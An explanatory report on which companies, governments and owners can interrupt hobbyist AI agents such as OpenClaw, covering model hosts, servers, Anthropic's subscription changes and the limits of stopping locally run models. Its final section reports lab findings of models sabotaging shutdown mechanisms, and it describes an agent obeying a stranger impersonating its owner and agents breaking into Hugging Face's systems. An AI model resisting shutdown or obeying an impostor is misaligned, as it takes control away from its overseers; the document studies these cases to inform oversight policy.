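Shutting down a rented server stops the whole agent, including its gateway, scheduled jobs and chat connections, and its memory files may be lost if the owner kept no copy. If a model company withdraws the model, the gateway and heartbeat keep running, but every call to the model fails until the owner picks another one. The same agent then resumes with its notes and history. A model company can therefore interrupt an agent, but whether the agent stays off depends on the owner.

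An agent that runs on a rented server and calls a hosted model can lose access to either one. If it runs on a home computer instead, it can lose only the model. If the model also runs at home, no company hosts either one. An internet provider could still disconnect the house, but that would affect everyone living there, and the agent would keep working with the files on its own machine.

### What each company can see and do

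| Company | What it can see | What it can withdraw | Who else loses out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model host | Prompts, replies and the customer's account | A key, an account or a whole model | One customer, or everyone who uses the model |
| Router | The same, plus the name of the program | The customer's access to every model it offers | The customer's other programs |
| Server company | The account and the server's network traffic | The server | Anything else the customer keeps on it |
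| Managed host | Nearly everything, since it runs the program | The customer's copy of the program | Usually only that customer |
| Chat platform | The account and, on some services, the messages | The chat connection | The owner's own conversations |

A company that hosts models sees every prompt and reply, and can match them to an account. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), the company doesn't see the agent's tools or what the agent does in the outside world. With OpenClaw, it can infer a good deal about both, because the runtime sends the results of each tool back to the model.

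People harmed by an agent can see what it did but not whose account is behind it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Chocron and colleagues propose a quicker way to link an agent to an account. Someone authorised to investigate puts a distinctive piece of text where the agent will read it, then asks the model host to search its logs from those few minutes. In tests with operators who weren't trying to hide, this found the right session almost every time. It can't find agents that run on their owners' own models, because no company holds the logs.

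Once a model host knows which account to close, it can act within minutes. *Beyond Training* (2026) defines a full off-switch for a hosting platform as written procedures for slowing a customer's access, suspending the customer, retiring a model and, in a catastrophe, closing the platform. Only four vendors have even part of this. Most of the existing procedures are for planned retirements and would be little use in an emergency. OpenAI, for example, gives advance notice by email before it withdraws an old model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks AI incident response plans third in cost-effectiveness among its proposals, and lists revoking API access and restricting what agents can do among the steps a provider may need to take.

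OpenRouter could cut off about 9 percent of all agents in the central estimate, since it serves 11 percent of the agents that use hosted models. It can recognise OpenClaw's requests, but refusing them all would also cut off the businesses that run OpenClaw.

Hosting companies know which customers used their one-click installs, and their terms of service generally let them suspend a server for abuse or non-payment. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, which hosted half the exposed copies in March, could together switch off a large share of the world's rented agents. Managed hosts have the most complete control because they can stop the program without affecting anything else, but they run only about a tenth of the agents.

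Chat platforms have little power to switch an agent off. If WhatsApp blocks an account, the agent can no longer talk to its owner, but it still wakes for its heartbeat and runs its scheduled jobs. Because the gateway is linked to the owner's own account, the block would also stop the owner from messaging friends and family there, and it would remove the easiest way to tell the agent to stop. An agent that takes instructions by chat may also obey the wrong person. Perez describes a case from the experiment by Shapira and colleagues in which a stranger changed a display name to match the owner's. On the stranger's instructions, the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights.

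Companies act on their terms of service because they have very little law to act on. Perez surveyed forty legal and policy instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping a system in only seven. No American law specific to AI gives anyone the power to halt a system already running. The EU's AI Act requires those who deploy high-risk systems to suspend them in some circumstances, but its definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so it has little bearing on a hobbyist whose agent sorts mail.

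### Why no one can recall released weights

When a company releases a model's weights, it publishes a file that anyone can copy, and the copies run without contacting the company. If the company later deletes the file from Hugging Face, new downloads from that page stop, but every existing copy still works. Changing the licence wouldn't disable those copies either. A model can also exist in many versions, as with the thousands of conversions of Qwen models that other people have put on Hugging Face.

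When several companies host the same open-weight model, an owner who loses access through one can switch to another, often under the same model name and at a similar price. Suppose ten companies each serve a tenth of the agents that use a model. Any one company can interrupt a tenth of those agents, but stopping them all for long would require all ten companies to act together, and even then an eleventh could start serving the model the next day.

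An open-weight model can still depend on one host in practice. Only StepFun served Step 5 Preview on OpenRouter, so it could have interrupted access there to the model that led OpenClaw's rankings. But its control was limited because any company with enough hardware could offer the same model, and NVIDIA already did.

Commercial models' safeguards can also block defenders. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), Hugging Face, a victim of the July break-in, first tried to analyse more than 17,000 records of the attack with commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. It then finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, where no other company could block it.

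### Anthropic's limits on subscriptions

The main test of a model company's leverage over hobbyist agents began with a dispute about money. In early 2026, many owners ran OpenClaw on Claude subscriptions that cost $20 to $200 a month, and some used hundreds or thousands of dollars' worth of tokens beyond what they paid. Zed, which makes a code editor, estimates that a subscription gave heavy agent users 15 to 30 times as much usage as the same money would buy through the API.

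Anthropic changed its position several times during the year:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect on an OpenClaw owner with a subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | Anthropic changes a setting on its servers | The agent suddenly stops working |
| Mid-February | New terms limit subscription logins to Anthropic's own apps | Using the login breaks the terms |
| 4 April | Subscriptions stop covering outside tools | The owner has to pay by usage |
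| 21 April | OpenClaw's developers report that Anthropic's staff allow the login again | The subscription works again through Anthropic's command-line tool |
| May | Anthropic announces monthly agent credits of $20 to $200 | From June, the agent would stop when the credit ran out unless the owner paid more |
| 15 June | Anthropic suspends the credit plan | The agent still uses the subscription |
| 7 October | Anthropic adds API credits to its Max, Ultra and Team plans | The subscription login works as before |

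The first two entries come from 凤凰网. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) dates the April change to April 5, but Anthropic's email to customers, quoted in TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026), gives April 4. The technology site KOCPC reported the reversal later that month, based on OpenClaw's documentation. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) covers June and October.

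In April, Anthropic softened the change by offering a one-time credit worth a month's subscription, discounts on extra usage and full refunds. Boris Cherny, who runs its coding tool Claude Code, said that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". Steinberger and the investor Dave Morin tried to talk the company out of the change and got it delayed by a week.

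VentureBeat stresses that Anthropic never cut OpenClaw off from Claude altogether, since owners could still pay through the API, so the change in April was mostly a very steep price rise. It lasted 17 days, if OpenClaw's developers understood Anthropic's staff correctly. But Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* still forbids outside developers to route requests through customers' subscription logins, and reserves the right to enforce this without notice, so an owner who relies on a subscription could lose that access again.

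Owners had replacements ready before the April change took effect. Hugging Face published its guide to moving an agent off Claude on 27 March, eight days before the change, which would fit the week's delay that Steinberger described. The guide recommended GLM-5 as a hosted model, calling this the fastest way to get a capable agent back. For people who wanted privacy and no API bill, it suggested running Qwen3.5 35B on a computer with 32 GB of memory. Hugging Face had an interest in the outcome because it provides access to hosted open-weight models.

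Other companies competed for the same customers. OpenAI, where Steinberger now works, continued to let OpenClaw use its subscription login. By June, OpenClaw's page on connecting to Claude, titled *Anthropic*, also pointed owners to subscription plans for Qwen, MiniMax and Z.ai's GLM models.

No one has published a count of how many owners switched, paid more or gave up. OpenRouter's data show no sign of a mass move to its service. OpenClaw and Hermes Agent together used 886 billion tokens a day there in early April and 783 billion on 26 May. A rush of former subscribers should have raised the total, unless the early-April figure already included them. Some may have gone to OpenAI's subscriptions, which OpenRouter's data don't cover. Claude models still had 23 percent of the tokens on OpenClaw's list in May, so many people were paying for Claude by usage.

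The reversal may also explain part of Claude's later fall to 2 percent on that list, because owners who had been buying Claude through OpenRouter could go back to a much cheaper subscription.

### Cut-offs by Google and by governments

Google was harsher than Anthropic. In February 2026 it restricted customers who had connected OpenClaw to Antigravity, its coding platform, and accused them of "malicious usage" that slowed the service for others. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that customers on a $250-a-month plan saw warnings that Google had disabled their accounts. *Google Restricts and Suspends AI Ultra and Antigravity Users* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident database, records that some people also lost access to their wider Google accounts. VentureBeat reported the same complaint from people who had connected their agents to Gmail.

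A company that supplies both a model and an email service can do much more damage than it needs to. Google later promised clear steps for restoring accounts but kept the ban. Tech Digest reported that Steinberger called the restrictions "draconian" and said OpenClaw would drop support for Antigravity. The restrictions ended some owners' use of one supplier but did not prevent an agent from running on another company's model.

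The US government has forced a faster and wider cut-off. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order barring foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was disabling both models for every customer. Perez explains that Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reported that access was back by the next day.

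The government based the order on export controls but has not explained that legal basis in public. The order shows that one letter can make a closed model unavailable worldwide in an evening. It is much weaker evidence that a government could stop agents this way, because Anthropic's other models stayed available and any OpenClaw owner who used Fable 5 could go back to Opus.

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's traffic during the ban, argues that developers moved to GLM instead. It found that Anthropic's share of the router's tokens fell from 20.7 to 17.6 percent in two weeks, while GLM's rose from zero to 6.7 percent. The zero must be wrong, because the study's own daily data show an older GLM model processing about 63 billion tokens a day before the ban, or nearly 2 percent of the total. Z.ai also released GLM-5.2 the same week, so some of the rise would probably have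 happened anyway. Anthropic's traffic fell by only 5 percent in absolute terms.

In March, China restricted OpenClaw through employers rather than suppliers. Government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them against installing it on office computers, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). Some employers also banned it from personal phones on the company's network. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) adds that several organisations had to report existing copies for security checks and possible removal.

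These details come from unnamed sources, and Reuters couldn't immediately verify them (Parashuraman, 2026, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*). Public warnings support the general picture. Heise's *AI bot hype in China* reports that China's cybersecurity centre advised authorities, state companies and banks not to install OpenClaw on work devices. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that the industry ministry's database of software flaws published security guidelines and that the central bank issued its own warning.

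None of these reports describes an order to cloud companies. In the same week, Tencent was hosting OpenClaw for more than 100,000 people. An employer can remove software from its own computers but has no control over an employee's privately rented server or home laptop. The warnings may still have influenced hobbyists. The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026) describes people on resale sites charging to uninstall the program, though some of their customers may have just lost interest.

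### How many agents each group could reach

The three cases of the estimate give the share of agents that each group of companies could interrupt:

| Who acts | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together | 60% | 45% | 28% |
| All server companies and managed hosts | 60% | 45% | 30% |
| All model hosts | 95% | 85% | 75% |
| All model hosts, server companies and managed hosts | 95% | 85% | 75% |
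| Only the owner | 5% | 15% | 25% |

The share for the three frontier companies is an upper limit because it counts all closed hosted models, including those made by other companies. In the central case, about 2 percent of all agents use closed models and have owners in China. If those models are Chinese, the three companies' share is 43 percent.

Server companies could stop only agents that model hosts could also stop, because the grid has no local models on rented servers. In the central case, 45 percent of agents could lose either the server or the model, 40 percent could lose only the model, and 15 percent could lose neither. One company can stop an agent in the first group, and the stop can be permanent if the owner doesn't rent another server.

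Reaching the 85 percent requires every model host to cooperate, so it is far harder than reaching the 45 percent. Dozens of companies in several countries serve open-weight models. In the central case, owners in China who don't use OpenRouter have a quarter of hosted-model agents, or 21 percent of all agents. Most of these owners probably rely on Chinese companies, which answer to the Chinese government.

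Interrupting an agent isn't the same as ending it, so the lasting effect depends on how many owners switch:

lasting effect = share of agents interrupted × share of owners who don't switch

If the three frontier companies cut off every personal agent and four-fifths of the affected owners switched, 9 percent of all agents would stop permanently. If half switched, 22.5 percent would stop. No published evidence shows what share of owners would switch, but what happened in April suggests it would be high, since owners had instructions, cheaper models and rival subscriptions within days.

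Such a move would also use up the three companies' leverage. In the first example, 36 percent of all agents would move from closed models to other sources, and almost every remaining agent would then run on an open-weight model. The companies can therefore stop an agent in an emergency only if they have not already driven its owner away over something less serious, such as the price of a subscription.

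### Neglected agents and unpaid bills

These percentages describe the average agent, but neglected agents may matter most for safety. An attentive owner can switch off a misbehaving agent without any company's help, while a neglected agent might go on sending messages or changing files for weeks before anyone notices.

A cut-off should work better on neglected agents, because no one is there to choose a new supplier. Unless the owner set up a backup model in advance, an agent that loses its model stops working. But neglected agents are hard to identify, because a model host sees the same heartbeats whether the owner is on holiday or has forgotten the agent.

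Many neglected agents stop because a bill goes unpaid, without anyone deciding to switch them off. A hosting company closes a rented server when the owner's card fails, and a model company rejects requests from an API key that has no credit. But many people wouldn't notice the charges for a small agent, which can be about $4 a month for a server and $1.20 for cached heartbeats on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. An agent that runs out of credit may also only pause. Under the plan that Anthropic suspended in June, it would have started again at the next billing cycle.

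An unpaid hosting bill can't stop an agent that runs on a Mac mini its owner has already paid for. If the agent calls a hosted model, an unpaid bill for the model can still stop it. If it uses a local model, it runs until someone unplugs the computer, the power fails or the software breaks.

The mix of neglected agents therefore changes over time. Suppose that each bill has a 5 percent chance of lapsing in any month, and each home computer a 2 percent chance of stopping for some other reason. An agent on a rented server with a hosted model has two bills, so it survives a month with a probability of 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent. At home, the probability is 0.95 × 0.98 with a hosted model, or about 93 percent, and 98 percent with a local one. Starting from the central estimate, the surviving agents would be:

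| Type of agent | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented server, hosted model | 45% | 31% | 19% |
| Home computer, hosted model | 40% | 41% | 35% |
| Home computer, local model | 15% | 28% | 46% |

After one year, 42 percent of the neglected agents would still be running, and after two years, 20 percent. Over those two years, the share of running agents that no company could stop would rise from 15 to 46 percent. These figures are based on invented probabilities, but the share would rise as long as bills lapse more often than home computers fail.

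The real effect may well be smaller. Owners with local models tend to be enthusiasts, who are less likely to forget a machine they spent weeks setting up. They would also notice the noise and electricity bill of a gaming PC left running. Local models are weaker than the best hosted ones, so a forgotten local agent can do less. Even with hosted models, the scheduled jobs in the experiment by Shapira and colleagues often failed. But local models are improving quickly, and a forgotten agent keeps whatever access to email and other accounts its owner gave it.

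### What research on rogue agents implies for hobbyist ones

Researchers who study how to stop a rogue AI system, one that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, make the same distinction between data centres and homes. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down systems in data centres as relatively straightforward, and stopping one that had spread across personal computers as much harder, perhaps impossible. It suggests studying last resorts such as shutting down parts of the electrical grid, which would do enormous harm to people who had nothing to do with the system.

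In this comparison, the location of a hobbyist agent's model matters more than the location of its host. The central estimate therefore puts 85 percent of agents in the group that is easier to switch off, although 55 percent run in homes. The paper also warns that finding the hardware behind a rogue system could be extremely difficult, and proposes stricter identity checks on people who rent computing power. These checks would help identify the owners of rented servers but would not affect agents run at home.

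Perez's review of laboratory tests shows why agents have to be stopped from outside. In one set of experiments, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs to finish a task, even when told to allow the shutdown. In a test with realistic, harmless scenarios, models resisted shutdown in about 16 percent of cases, and Perez cautions that no one knows how often this happens in ordinary use. A model company can close an account without the model's cooperation. The owner of a local agent can also stop it without the model's cooperation, but has to do it themselves.

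People don't always stop a system when they have the means to. Perez had two language models classify incidents from a public database of AI harms, and in about 80 percent of the 1,213 that remained after screening, no one had stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly technical for agents and mostly legal authority for harms such as deepfakes and fraud. Few of these incidents involved personal agents like OpenClaw. Those may well differ, because a model host already has the technical means to close an account.

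Perez proposes a legal duty to keep a working way to stop an agent at every point where one is possible, and emergency powers for governments over the infrastructure that agents run on. These powers would reach most hobbyist agents through the companies that host their models. The powers would need limits, because a government could wrongly order a stop. In June, Anthropic's customers around the world lost access to two models in a dispute over what Anthropic called a narrow flaw. Powers over companies would not reach an agent that uses a local model on someone's home computer, so a government would have to find the computer and deal with its owner directly.
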